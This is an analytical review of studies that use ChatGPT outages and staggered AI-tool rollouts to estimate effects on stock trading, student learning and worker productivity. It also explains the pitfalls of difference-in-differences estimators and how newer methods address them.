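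The number of outages limits how much anyone can conclude, however many shares the data cover. Suppose trading in a given hour typically differs by 12% from its average over the previous week. With eight outages, the average change would have a standard error of 12% ÷ √8, or about 4.2%. A fall of 10% would then be 2.4 standard errors from zero, but a fall of 6% would be only 1.4.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) extended the period to the end of 2024, which gave 21 outages, and looked at small private investors. American brokers often fill these investors' orders away from the exchanges at a fraction of a cent better than the public price, so researchers can identify the trades by their fractional-cent prices. The paper compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. The volume of these trades fell by 5.6% and their number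 by 6.3%.

The two studies probably share much of their evidence, because He's list also includes eight outages between February and August 2023. That overlap would make the confirmation less independent.

### Hedge funds and the missing hours

Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, used outages to argue that AI makes hedge funds more money. They could not see which funds used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from the funds' trades. They had ChatGPT score transcripts of companies' conference calls on 14 topics, such as expected hiring and investment, then measured how much adding those scores to ordinary financial data helped explain each fund's purchases and sales. Funds at the 75th percentile of this measure earned 3% to 5% more per year, after adjustment for risk, than funds at the 25th percentile.

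A fund whose staff read the same transcripts carefully could score well without using any AI. The outage test is meant to address this objection, because if ChatGPT is responsible for the advantage, the advantage should shrink when ChatGPT is unreliable. Sheng and colleagues report that the advantage was 64% to 80% smaller in quarters with many outages.

The reduction is implausibly large. Sheng and colleagues counted 42 outages between January 2023 and March 2024, of which only 13 lasted more than an hour. Even if all 42 had fallen in a single quarter and lasted four hours on average, ChatGPT would have been down for 168 of about 2,190 hours, or 8% of the time, which should not remove two thirds of its benefit. They reply that frequent failures may have put managers off using it altogether, which is possible, but they have no data on this.

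The test also rests on two quarters at most, the first and third of 2023. Other unusual events in those months, such as the American bank failures of March 2023, could have changed the funds' returns. The comparison quarters also include July to September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Funds could already use an earlier version of the model through OpenAI's programming interface, but ChatGPT could not have had an outage that quarter, so including it helps little in measuring the effect of outages.

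### New trading programs on Ethereum

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, used data from Ethereum to separate an outage's effect on trading from its effect on preparing to trade, a distinction that share-trading records do not show. Ethereum is a public ledger on which anyone can publish programs that hold and exchange digital currencies. It records each new program and each trade the program later makes. Wu combined these records with a new registry of 5,868 failures in 2025 and 2026 at 30 technology providers, 17 of which build AI models.

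Many of the programs do arbitrage, which means buying a currency where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, all within one transaction. During OpenAI outages, releases of new trading programs fell to 0.68 of their usual rate (95% interval 0.48 to 0.94). Arbitrage by existing programs continued at 0.99 of its usual rate during outages at all AI companies combined (0.96 to 1.02). These results fit the fact that a programmer can use a chatbot for hours while writing a program, but the program itself has to act within milliseconds to win and can't wait several seconds for a chatbot's answer.

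However, the two figures cover different outages. Few traders may depend on the smaller AI companies, in which case including those companies' outages would shrink any measured effect on arbitrage. Wu's separate comparison for OpenAI and Anthropic is more useful here. It also showed no drop in arbitrage, and it was precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about a tenth relative to nearby days.

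Wu also followed what happened in the days after an eight-hour failure at OpenAI or Anthropic:

| Days after the failure | Accounts releasing a new trading program (usual rate = 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Wu's explanation is that an outage delays programs in final testing on the same day and programs at an earlier stage two days later, and that the delayed work then comes out. The rebound on the third day is within the margin of error, so the data do not show whether programmers caught up or abandoned some of the work.

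These percentages are based on small counts. Ethereum traders released 2,892 such programs in 768 days, fewer than four a day. At that rate, they would have released about 140 during the roughly 890 hours of OpenAI outages in the registry, so a drop of a third means about 45 fewer programs.

Evidence from Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, is mixed. During OpenAI outages, traders there directly released 24% fewer new programs of all kinds. The total on Ethereum also fell by 22% on the day of an eight-hour failure, but Wu traced that drop to a handful of accounts that had paused bulk releases of programs unrelated to trading. A few heavy users could also explain the Base figure. Across all AI companies' outages, releases of new trading programs on Base did not change.

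### Is the timing of an outage random?

An outage approximates random assignment only if it is unrelated to whatever else affects trading or programming that day. The evidence on causes is incomplete. He could identify the cause of 11 of the 21 outages, including software bugs, database trouble and a power failure at a cloud provider's data centre, and none had a plausible link to the stock market. In Wu's registry, 95% of the AI companies' incident reports give no cause. Among those that do, the cause is a failure at a cloud provider in 27% of cases and too much demand in 19%.

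Outages caused by overload could bias the estimated drop in trading in either direction. If busy traders overwhelm ChatGPT, the outage occurs when trading is heavier than usual, and the estimated drop is too small. The estimate would be too large only if other users, such as students before an exam, caused the overload on a day when investors happened to be trading less than usual.

Cloud failures are the more serious threat, because they can take down brokers, news services and programmers' other tools along with the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues searched the news for other failures at the same times. Wu adjusted for recorded failures at cloud companies on the same day, and the drop in new trading programs barely changed, from 0.67 of the usual rate to 0.66. This adjustment can't account for unrecorded failures.

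Wu's better safeguard is a comparison with the other programs that the same people publish, most of which have nothing to do with trading. A broken cloud service should delay those too, but the number of accounts releasing any program on the day of an outage was 0.94 times normal (interval 0.84 to 1.05). The difference between trading programs and all programs is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Cheng and colleagues' finding about companies with fresh news provides a similar safeguard for the stock market, because a broker's failure would also stop trading in companies without news.

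One result on Ethereum still suggests that the timing of the outages may not be entirely random. When the value of a borrower's collateral falls too far, other traders' programs can liquidate the loan, which means repaying part of it and taking collateral at a discount. These programs also run without a chatbot, yet in Wu's main sample, liquidations during outages dropped to about a quarter of their rate on nearby days. The outages may have happened to coincide with calm periods, when few borrowers were in trouble, but Wu reports the question as unresolved.

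Official start times can cause a different error because they may be late. Coinlive's *Global Outage Sparks Panic as ChatGPT Goes Dark for Five Hours* (undated) describes an outage in which users began reporting problems about two hours before OpenAI acknowledged them. A researcher who compared trading just before and just after the official start would count those two hours as normal time and underestimate the drop. The study by He largely avoids this error because its comparison hours come from other days. Late reporting also cannot explain the 30-minute delay in Cheng and colleagues' results, because if ChatGPT failed earlier than OpenAI announced, the true delay was longer. Wu's registry uses the earliest start given in any report, including reports that companies publish afterwards.

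Switching has become easier since 2023. Cheng told Lee that large financial institutions now use several companies' models, so an outage at one need not stop them. The estimates may therefore understate what losing every chatbot would do. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a 2026 study by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic that separates outages at one provider from outages at several of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. This is a sensible way to measure switching, but several chatbots are most likely to fail together when a cloud service they share has failed, which is also when other financial services are most likely to be down.

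He also ran a placebo test, as if each outage had happened a day earlier, and found no statistically significant effect. He concludes that the drop is unique to the real outages, but the test supports this only weakly. The estimates for trading volume and number of trades were 2.3 and 2.4 standard errors below zero for the real outages, and 1.34 and 1.64 below zero for the false ones. If the standard errors were similar in both tests, the estimated drops for the false outages were about 3% in volume and 4% in number of trades, more than half of the real effect. Trading may simply have been lighter around those dates than in the week before.

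The study may overstate how much trading fell during the outage of March 20, 2023. It compared that afternoon with the same hours on March 13, 14, 16 and 17, the week after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when American share trading was exceptionally heavy. If those days were a quarter busier than normal, an ordinary afternoon on March 20 would look like a 20% fall. This outage accounts for about 9% of all the outage minutes in the study, so on a simple average it could contribute nearly 2 of the 5.6 percentage points. The study adjusts for each share's volatility, which probably removes some of the distortion, but it doesn't adjust for how busy the whole market was.

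Researchers could run a stronger placebo test by drawing 21 ordinary days at random, assigning them the same clock times as the real outages, and repeating this a thousand times.

### Why trading volume cannot show who gained

If trading volume falls whenever ChatGPT is down, and not just because outages happen on quiet days, some investors must be using ChatGPT in a way that affects their trading. The drop in volume doesn't show whether ChatGPT helps them. Suppose a chatbot's summary persuades someone to buy 100 shares at $20. Volume rises by 100 shares whether the price then goes to $21 and she gains $100, or goes to $19 and she loses $100. The seller misses the same gain or avoids the same loss, so the trade leaves the two of them no better off as a group, and they pay the costs of trading. Some people may be better off during an outage, since private investors often trade too much.

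Researchers have also studied how prices behave during outages, but they disagree about why prices move less. In Cheng and colleagues' study, prices moved less during outages, and individual trades shifted them less. They take this as a sign that well-informed investors were trading less. In He's study, volatility also fell, by 9%, but He attributes this to a break in herding. On this account, ChatGPT normally gives many small investors similar answers, which leads them to make the same mistakes, and those mistakes move prices.

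He tests this by checking whether price movements last. If investors sell because they know something, the price should fall and stay down, whereas after an overreaction it should recover. On ordinary days, the price fell within minutes of heavy selling by private investors and recovered after three to five days. The recovery was weaker after selling during outages. This supports He's account, but the difference between outages and ordinary days is significant only at the 10% level, and it is not significant after five days.

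He's results for buying suggest the opposite, that private investors bought less wisely without ChatGPT. On ordinary days, prices tended to keep rising after private investors bought, which by He's criterion suggests that these investors had useful information. Three days after purchases made during outages, prices were lower than the ordinary pattern predicts, and this difference is more clearly significant than any of those for selling over the same days. He gives more weight to selling, arguing that people think harder about it because they can sell only what they already own. The table contains 14 such comparisons, so one strong result may also be due to chance.

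Bid-ask spreads widened in Italy during the ban but narrowed in the United States during outages, according to both He and an earlier version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024), so they do not settle the dispute. Both findings could be right. During an outage of an hour or two, dealers may feel safer because the best-informed investors have lost a tool. During a four-week ban, analysts publish less, so everyone who depends on their reports knows less.

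Studies also disagree about which investors benefit. Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which private investors' trades began to follow AI readings of company news soon after ChatGPT's release, and stopped during outages. Chong reports that Cheng and colleagues found that volume fell more among institutions and concluded the opposite, that ChatGPT increases institutions' advantage. Neither pattern shows whether anyone profited, because following a chatbot's opinion can lose money and an institution that trades more does not necessarily trade better.

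*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the questions that investors put to a chatbot and found that chatbot use was associated with better-informed trading. But investors choose when to ask, and they may ask most when there is something to learn. The Italian ban removed that choice. According to a summary of their study, Even-Tov and colleagues used the ban to examine investors' portfolios. Without ChatGPT, people's holdings became more alike and the value of their portfolios fluctuated more, but their risk-adjusted returns did not change. This suggests that ChatGPT had helped them spread their risks but had not improved their returns for the risk they took.

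## ChatGPT outages and what university students learned

The trading studies measured what people did while ChatGPT was down. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, used outages to look for a later effect. A student who has to write her own code during an outage may do better on the next exercise than if she had copied an answer from ChatGPT.

The study covered 113 master's students who took one of two data science courses at a European university in spring 2023. The courses used the programming language Python. Students had three days for each homework assignment, and a website graded every attempt immediately and allowed unlimited retries. The data cover 6,594 answers to as many as 65 questions per student. Grades ran from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.95.

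### Inferring who used ChatGPT

Lehmann and colleagues could not see who used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from students' code. They put each question to ChatGPT's model 50 times and measured how closely a student's final answer matched the nearest result. The score is based on how many characters must change to turn one text into the other. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical, and averaged 0.42. They also added up each student's scores on all earlier questions, so ten answers with a score of 0.5 give a cumulative similarity of 5.

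This measure is rough. A short exercise may have only one sensible answer, which a student and a chatbot will both write. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain a concept and then writes her own code will score low, so the measure detects copying much better than tutoring. The students' answers were also closer to a classmate's (0.71 on average) than to ChatGPT's, either because they copied from each other or because they had attended the same lectures.

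An ordinary regression that controlled for each student's average grade and each question's difficulty linked a fully copied answer to a grade 0.18 higher on that question. Each earlier answer the student had fully copied was linked to a grade 0.018 lower. But a student who takes a second job halfway through the course may start copying more and doing worse, even if copying does her no harm. Lehmann and colleagues used outages to address this problem.

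### From outages to grades in two stages

The researchers' instrument is the number of seconds of outage that overlapped with a student's work on a question. If she worked from 9:00 to 11:00 and OpenAI's status page listed an interruption from 9:30 to 10:00, her overlap is 1,800 seconds. They also added up the overlap over earlier questions.

In the first stage, a regression predicts each student's similarity to ChatGPT from her outage seconds. The predictions differ between students only because of outages and the factors the regression adjusts for, such as the number of questions already answered. In the second stage, another regression relates grades to these predictions instead of the actual similarity. A second job can then distort the result only if it is related to a student's exposure to outages.

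In an invented example, students who have had ten more hours of outage so far have a cumulative similarity 0.5 lower and score 0.03 higher on the next question. The estimated effect of each answer copied in full is therefore 0.03 ÷ (−0.5) = −0.06. The same division turned the effect of access into the effect of use in Ni and colleagues' experiment at Alibaba.

Lehmann and colleagues also found a figure of −0.06, with a standard error of 0.02 and a 95% interval from about −0.10 to −0.02. They estimated the effect of copying on the current question's grade at −0.35, with a standard error of 0.56. On a scale from 0 to 1, that gives an interval from about −1.4 to +0.7, which is too wide to show whether copying raised or lowered the grade.

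The −0.06 is three times the ordinary estimate. Measurement error can explain part of the difference, because random errors in measuring ChatGPT use shrink an ordinary estimate towards zero and a good instrument corrects for them. But the effect still looks too large. Suppose a student's answers are 0.1 closer to ChatGPT's than a classmate's on each of 50 questions. Her cumulative similarity is then 5 higher, which should lower her score by 0.30. In a class that averages 0.95, this modest difference in habits would bring her down to about 0.65. At the end of the interval nearest zero, she would lose 0.10, which is easier to believe.

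### A shaky first stage

Outages reduced similarity to ChatGPT on the current question (p = 0.005), and cumulative outages reduced cumulative similarity (p = 0.002). An instrument can pass this significance test and still be too weak, because the estimate comes from dividing by the fall in similarity, and any error in that fall carries over into the result. If chance made the fall in the example look like 0.25 instead of 0.5, the estimate would double to −0.12. Weak instruments also tend to give margins of error that are too narrow.

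Economists often look for an F-statistic, which measures how well the instruments predict use, of at least 10. The two p-values correspond to F-statistics of about 8 and 10. The paper's table lists 13.9 for current similarity and 5.6 for cumulative similarity, but it is unclear whether these figures are for the outages alone or include the other factors as well. For cumulative similarity, on which the main result depends, the instrument is borderline at best. Readers also can't tell how much an hour of outage changed students' behaviour, because the table gives outages in seconds and rounds the coefficients to two decimal places, so they appear as −0.00.

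A few students also had far more exposure than the rest. The average cumulative overlap was about 4 hours, but the highest was about 230 hours. If these students happened to do well late in the course, they could account for much of the result. Repeating the analysis without them would test this.

In any case, no student can have worked through 230 hours of outage, because according to the same table none spent more than about 119 hours on all the questions together. Lehmann and colleagues may have counted simultaneous incident reports more than once. The average of 15 minutes of outage for every 47 minutes of work is also odd, because ChatGPT was unreliable in spring 2023 but was not down for a third of the time. The study included every interruption that mentioned ChatGPT, so many were probably minor faults during which students could still use it.

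### Longer work means more outage

Students who work longer will run into more outages, and writing code takes longer than pasting it. Students who rarely use ChatGPT will therefore accumulate more outage seconds, and the first stage will show a correlation between outages and less copying even if no outage changed anyone's behaviour. If the slower students also learn more because they practise more, that difference will wrongly appear in the second stage as an effect of ChatGPT use.

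Lehmann and colleagues adjust for the minutes each student spent on a question, which removes the problem if each extra minute has the same effect. That assumption is doubtful because the longest time for one question was more than 26 hours, so the recorded times evidently include breaks and sleep. An outage can also make the work itself take longer, and adjusting for something the outage changed can introduce a new error.

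A better method would be to calculate how much outage time each student should have expected. A researcher could keep a student's working hours fixed, move the outages to random times and record how much they overlapped with those hours, then repeat this a thousand times. The difference between the student's actual overlap and the average of these results would be due to luck and not to how long the student worked.

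### What people do when a chatbot disappears

The method also requires that students don't reschedule their work around outages, and that outages affect grades only through ChatGPT use. Homework records can't show what students did instead of using ChatGPT. Some evidence comes from *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), in which Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to give up chatbots for four working days and make a diary entry whenever they wanted to use a chatbot. The study had no comparison group, and its participants had agreed to the break, unlike students caught by an outage. It can't show how common each reaction is, but it shows some reactions that studies of outages could look for.

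Some participants put work off until the four days were over. One said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment. Students with three days to do their homework could also wait for an outage to end. If a student leaves a question open until ChatGPT returns and then copies the answer, the data show a long outage and no drop in copying, which weakens the first stage.

If a student switches during an outage to questions she can solve alone, her answers will be original and mostly correct. The outage will seem to have reduced copying and raised grades when it only changed the order of her work. Adjusting for each question's average difficulty doesn't solve this, because she chooses questions by how hard she finds them. Outages can also seem to raise later grades if she works through them mainly in weeks when she feels confident and the confidence lasts.

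Participants also left 181 questions unanswered, just under 3% of the total, and Lehmann and colleagues excluded them. If outages caused some of these omissions, the hardest questions are missing from the data and the remaining grades are too high.

Other participants used search engines, which they found laborious, or asked people, whom they were reluctant to bother. Two found human help more useful than a chatbot's. For a student who asks a classmate for help, the estimate compares copying from ChatGPT with getting that help, rather than with working alone. If the classmate's code came from ChatGPT, the student's similarity score will barely fall. Lehmann and colleagues adjust for how closely students' answers match each other, but an outage can also change how closely they match.

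Participants who did the work themselves took longer, and one described working overtime. They also reported understanding their work better. Of their responses, this one best fits the idea that practice explains the higher grades.

An outage takes away ChatGPT's explanations along with its answers. Students who were learning from those explanations may get lower grades later. Because the similarity score doesn't measure tutoring, the calculation will attribute those lower grades to the fall in copying and understate the harm copying does.

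Even if all the conditions hold, including that outages come at random times, the estimate of −0.06 applies only to students whose use changed because of an outage. These students were working during the outage, would otherwise have copied from ChatGPT, and did not wait for it to return. The average gives the most weight to students with the most outage time. The effect could be quite different for students who never copy or who always wait.

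### Two experiments with random access

Lehmann and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments at a German university, mostly with Python beginners. Participants were randomly assigned to practise for 45 minutes with or without ChatGPT, and then took a 20-question test without it. The table shows how many questions they solved on average in tests before and after practising.

| | Before | After | Gain |
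|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (107 people), no ChatGPT | 3.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| First experiment, ChatGPT | 3.6 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Second experiment (69 people), no ChatGPT | 2.6 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Second experiment, ChatGPT | 3.7 | 8.8 | 5.0 |

Neither difference in gains is statistically significant. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports effects of 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations, which are also not significant. These figures match the gaps in the final scores, and more than half of the gap in the second experiment existed before anyone had used ChatGPT.

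In an earlier version of their paper, Lehmann and colleagues reported a significant benefit of 1.9 questions in the second experiment, after adjusting for prior skill and a few other traits. A revision also adjusts for age, study habits and academic grades, which were better in the ChatGPT group to begin with. The estimated benefit in the revision is about 0.9 questions among participants who used the tool they were given, with a standard error of about 0.9. With only 69 people, whether the result is significant can depend on the choice of adjustments.

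The experiments do suggest that how people use ChatGPT matters. In the first, the laboratory's software accidentally blocked copying and pasting, and participants with ChatGPT sent 4.5 messages on average. In the second, where they could copy and paste, they sent 7.5. Those who asked for more solutions understood less of what they had practised, while those who asked for explanations did better. But participants chose what to ask, and those who were struggling may have asked for more solutions. The link between requests for solutions and final scores disappears once Lehmann and colleagues account for the total number of messages, although the two counts are so closely related that they are hard to separate.

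Stronger evidence comes from six experiments that Contractor and Reyes collected, in which researchers randomly chose some learners to steer away from letting the AI do the work. This raised later test scores in four of the experiments, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

The experiments don't necessarily contradict the outage study, because they estimate the effect of access to AI, which students can use to get good explanations as well as to copy. Contractor and Reyes' own trial gave about half of 211 American undergraduates access to AI during a 35-minute study session. Those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without AI. Students who had AI write for them submitted much better essays than the group without access, but their essays a week later were no better. That comparison is based on about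 seven people, who again chose how to use the tool.

The experiments also tested people without AI, whereas the outage study used homework grades, and students could use ChatGPT for the later homework too. Homework grades can be a poor measure of learning. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proofs in which students who got an AI tutor early scored 2.7 points higher on homework until the others got it too, but did no better in exams. Similarly, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) found that, across ten studies of programming students, AI had almost no effect on exam results when students took the exam without it (−0.06 standard deviations) and a large effect when they could use it (0.76).

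The scores in the outage study probably hide some of the harm, because a student who had learned little could still copy the next answer and get full marks, and an average of 0.95 leaves little room for differences to show. A closed-book exam at the end of the course would measure learning better. It could also detect losses that build up too slowly to appear in an experiment lasting an afternoon. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) found such losses building up over about two years among Chinese school students.

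## AI tools given to workers at different times

When a firm gives its staff an AI tool in waves, researchers can compare those who have it with those still waiting. The best-known study of this kind, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large business software company. Access to an AI assistant raised the number of customer problems they solved per hour by 15% on average.

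The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. Most of the rollout took place in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, about two years before ChatGPT. According to Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's manuscript of November 2024, some agents waited longer than others because each needed a three-hour training session, and only two people ran the sessions, alongside their other work. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid leaving customers waiting. The share of the average team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021. The company had also capped the number of users, and 3,517 agents did not get the assistant during the study.

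Managers chose who got the assistant first, and they seem to have favoured stronger agents. Agents who later received it solved 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never received it. With the assistant, agents solved 2.5. Comparing them with agents who never had it would therefore put the gain at nearly half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead used a difference-in-differences regression and estimated a gain of 0.30 problems an hour, or 15% of the earlier average of 1.97.

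That regression also adjusts for how long each agent had been in the job, which matters because new agents improve quickly even without AI. Agents without the assistant solved about 1.8 problems an hour when they started and about 2.5 after eight to ten months, a rise more than twice as large as the estimated effect of AI. Without the adjustment, the estimated effect is 0.37 problems an hour.

The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems with the assistant, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. (These figures replace the 14% average and 34% for novices in the first version of the paper, from 2023.) Skill was measured by performance over the previous three months, so some agents in the bottom fifth had probably performed unusually badly in that period and would have improved without the assistant. The results by length of service don't have this problem,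 and they show a similar pattern. Agents in their first month solved about 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing.

The most skilled agents also did slightly worse on two measures of quality, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction. Ni and colleagues found similar effects in the experiment at Alibaba, which assigned access at random. When the top fifth of agents had the assistant, customers gave them lower ratings and came back more often with the same problem.

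The assistant sometimes broke down, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used those outages to test whether agents had come to depend on it. Compared with before they ever used the assistant, agents finished chats 10% to 15% faster when it was working and 15% to 25% faster during outages. Outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise, so the difference between the two may not be real, but there was no sign that agents had lost skills. The gain during outages was larger for agents who had had the assistant longer. It appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely but not among those who had mostly ignored them. This suggests that agents were learning from the assistant.

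### How a regression can turn gains into zero

For decades, economists analysed staggered adoption like this with a two-way fixed effects regression, which has one constant for each person or group and one for each period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 15% comes from such a regression. The method can give badly wrong estimates, as an invented example shows. Two equally large groups of workers get a tool, the early group in month 2 and the late group in month 3. The figures are tasks per worker.

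| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Late group | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Output has no underlying trend, so without the tool both groups would have stayed at 10 tasks. The tool raised the early group's output by 2 tasks in month 2 and by 6 in month 3, and the late group's by 2 in month 3. These three effects average 3.3 tasks, but the two-way fixed effects regression gives an estimate of exactly 0.

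In this example, the regression is the average of two difference-in-differences calculations. One covers months 1 and 2, when the early group gets the tool and the late group is still without it:

(12 − 10) − (10 − 10) = +2.

This is a valid comparison. The other covers months 2 and 3, when the late group gets the tool and the early group serves as the comparison:

(12 − 10) − (16 − 12) = −2.

Here the early group is an already-treated control, a group that already has the tool but is wrongly used as the comparison for a later adopter. Its rise from 12 to 16 is an effect of the tool, but the calculation subtracts it from the late group's gain as if it would have happened to everyone anyway. The regression averages +2 and −2 to get 0. If the early group had reached 18 in month 3, the second calculation would give 2 − 6 = −4 and the regression would give −1, so a tool that helped every worker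 would appear to harm them.

The error occurs because the effect grows. If the early group had stayed at 12, the second calculation would give 2 − 0 = +2, and the regression would correctly give 2. But the effect of an AI tool may well grow, because people get better at using it and its maker keeps improving it.

Andrew Goodman-Bacon's *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021) showed that the same thing happens with any number of groups and periods. The regression estimate is always a weighted average of simple two-group comparisons, some of which use already-treated groups as controls. Larger groups get more weight, and so do groups that adopt near the middle of the study. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020) described the fault differently, by calculating the weight of each true effect in the result. In the table, the regression computes 1 × 2 − ½ × 6 +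 ½ × 2 = 0, so the largest effect, 6, has a negative weight.

Including workers who never get the tool reduces the problem. If a third group of the same size stayed at 10 throughout, the regression would give 2, which is better than 0 but still well below 3.3, because the early group's gain of 6 now has a weight of zero.

### Estimators that leave out the bad comparisons

Several newer methods solve the problem by comparing people who have the tool only with people who do not have it yet. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's (2021) method estimates a separate effect for each adoption group in each period. With the third group included, it recovers all three effects, +2, +6 and +2.

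The researcher must then decide how to average these effects. Counting every group and month equally gives 3.3. Averaging within each group first gives 4 for the early group and 2 for the late group, or 3 overall. Looking only at the first month of use gives 2. All three are correct but measure different things, so two studies can disagree without either being wrong. Without the third group, the method can estimate only the first effect, because everyone has the tool by month 3, but the old regression still produces a number for the whole period.

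Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham (2021) addressed the same problem in event studies. When people adopt at different times, an ordinary event study's estimate for, for example, two months before adoption may contain effects from months after it, so a graph can show a false earlier trend or hide a real one. Their method estimates each adoption group's path separately, then averages the paths, weighted by group size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this method and found that productivity jumped in the first month, rose a little more in the second and then stayed level.

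Stacking is a simpler method in which the researcher builds a small dataset for each adoption date, containing the people who started using the tool then and people who remained without it throughout the same months, and analyses all the datasets in one regression. Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues (2019) used this approach to study minimum wages. The regression still determines how much each dataset counts, so the estimate may not be the average the researcher wants.

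Kirill Borusyak, Xavier Jaravel and Jann Spiess developed an imputation method that first sets aside every observation of someone who has the tool. It uses the remaining observations to estimate a constant for each person and each period, then uses these constants to predict what users would have done without the tool. In the example, the predictions are all 10, and subtracting them from 12, 16 and 12 gives effects of 2, 6 and 2. Imputation uses the data efficiently when trends were parallel throughout the period before adoption, but a divergence long before adoption can distort its predictions.

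Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried four newer estimators on their own data:

| Estimator | Extra problems solved per hour | 95% interval | As a share of 1.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way fixed effects | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.36 | 15% |
| De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 | 11% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.61 | 25% |
| Sun and Abraham | 0.52 | 0.34 to 0.71 | 26% |
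| Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess | 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.71 | 29% |

They describe the results as similar. All five estimates are clearly positive, but the largest is more than two and a half times the smallest, and two of the newer methods give intervals entirely above the standard regression's. Using agents who already had the assistant as controls probably explains only a little of this, because the gain levelled off after two months and most agents never received the assistant. The estimators also average over different agents and months. The basic version of De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's estimator measures only the effect when agents first start using the assistant, which may be why its result is the lowest. The methods may also differ in how well they remove the improvement new agents normally make. A range of about 10% to 30% for the increase in output is safer than the single figure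 of 15%.

### What the new estimators do not fix

All of these methods still assume parallel trends, and they can't correct for deliberately chosen timing. If managers gave the assistant first to agents who were about to improve anyway, every estimate in the table is too high. To address this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date when the first member of an agent's team got access as an instrument for the agent's own date. The estimate rose to 0.55, which suggests that favouritism within teams had not inflated the result. But the instrument doesn't help if managers started with teams that were about to improve.

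In August 2020, the company ran a pilot with about 50 agents and randomly chose half of them to get the assistant. This would have allowed a better check, but the researchers could not find out who had been in the control group. They instead compared the 22 agents who received the assistant with all agents who did not yet have it. The gain was 0.20 problems solved an hour, or about 10%.

The methods also don't account for anticipation automatically, so the researcher still has to know when people learned that the tool was coming. Tests of earlier trends remain weak, and separate estimates for many small adoption groups can make them weaker. For example, data from a group of 15 people who all start in March give a very imprecise estimate of how they were doing in January.

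*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth, 2023) develops a full method for allowing some drift between the groups and reporting a range of effects, as an alternative to testing for parallel trends before adoption. Suppose that future users were already pulling ahead of the comparison group by 0.1 tasks each month. Once they have the tool, their lead is 0.5 tasks larger than in the last month before adoption, and by the third month it is 0.9 tasks larger.

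One version of the method limits the drift in each later month to a multiple of the largest earlier drift. With a multiple of 1, the drift could be up to 0.1 in either direction in the first month and could build up to 0.3 by the third. The effect is then between 0.4 and 0.6 in the first month and between 0.6 and 1.2 in the third. Long-run effects are easier to doubt because drift has had longer to accumulate. Explaining away the whole effect takes a multiple of 5 in the first month, but only 3 in the third.

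The other version assumes that the earlier drift continues and limits how much its pace can change. If the pace stays the same, the effects are 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 in the first month and 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 in the third. If the pace can change by up to 0.02 each month, the third-month effect lies between 0.48 and 0.72. This version suits slow trends, such as one group's steadily rising pay, while the multiple suits sudden, irregular shocks.

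In practice, both ranges also widen to allow for sampling error. A study with too little data to detect an earlier drift therefore gets a wide range, whereas it would have passed the old test. But the researcher cannot calculate which multiple to choose.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the target of using AI to double each person's monthly accepted pull requests within a year. The company put no limit on spending on AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

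The target applied to everyone from the same day, so its effect can't be separated from other changes that summer. He and colleagues instead used the different months in which 451 developers started using Cursor or Claude Code, two AI coding tools. Another 113 developers never used either. The start dates came from the tools' usage logs, which are more reliable than dates inferred from people's work.

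| Method | Estimated change in monthly pull requests |
|---|---|
| One constant per developer and one for the whole period after the mandate | +42% |
| Two-way fixed effects | +22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | +18%, not significant |
| Imputation | +14%, significant only at the 10% level |

The first method, which He and colleagues use as their baseline, makes a single adjustment for all company-wide changes after the mandate. Output kept rising over the next ten months, and more developers used AI in the later months, so the estimated effect of AI includes part of the general rise. Adding a separate constant for each month cuts the estimate by about half.

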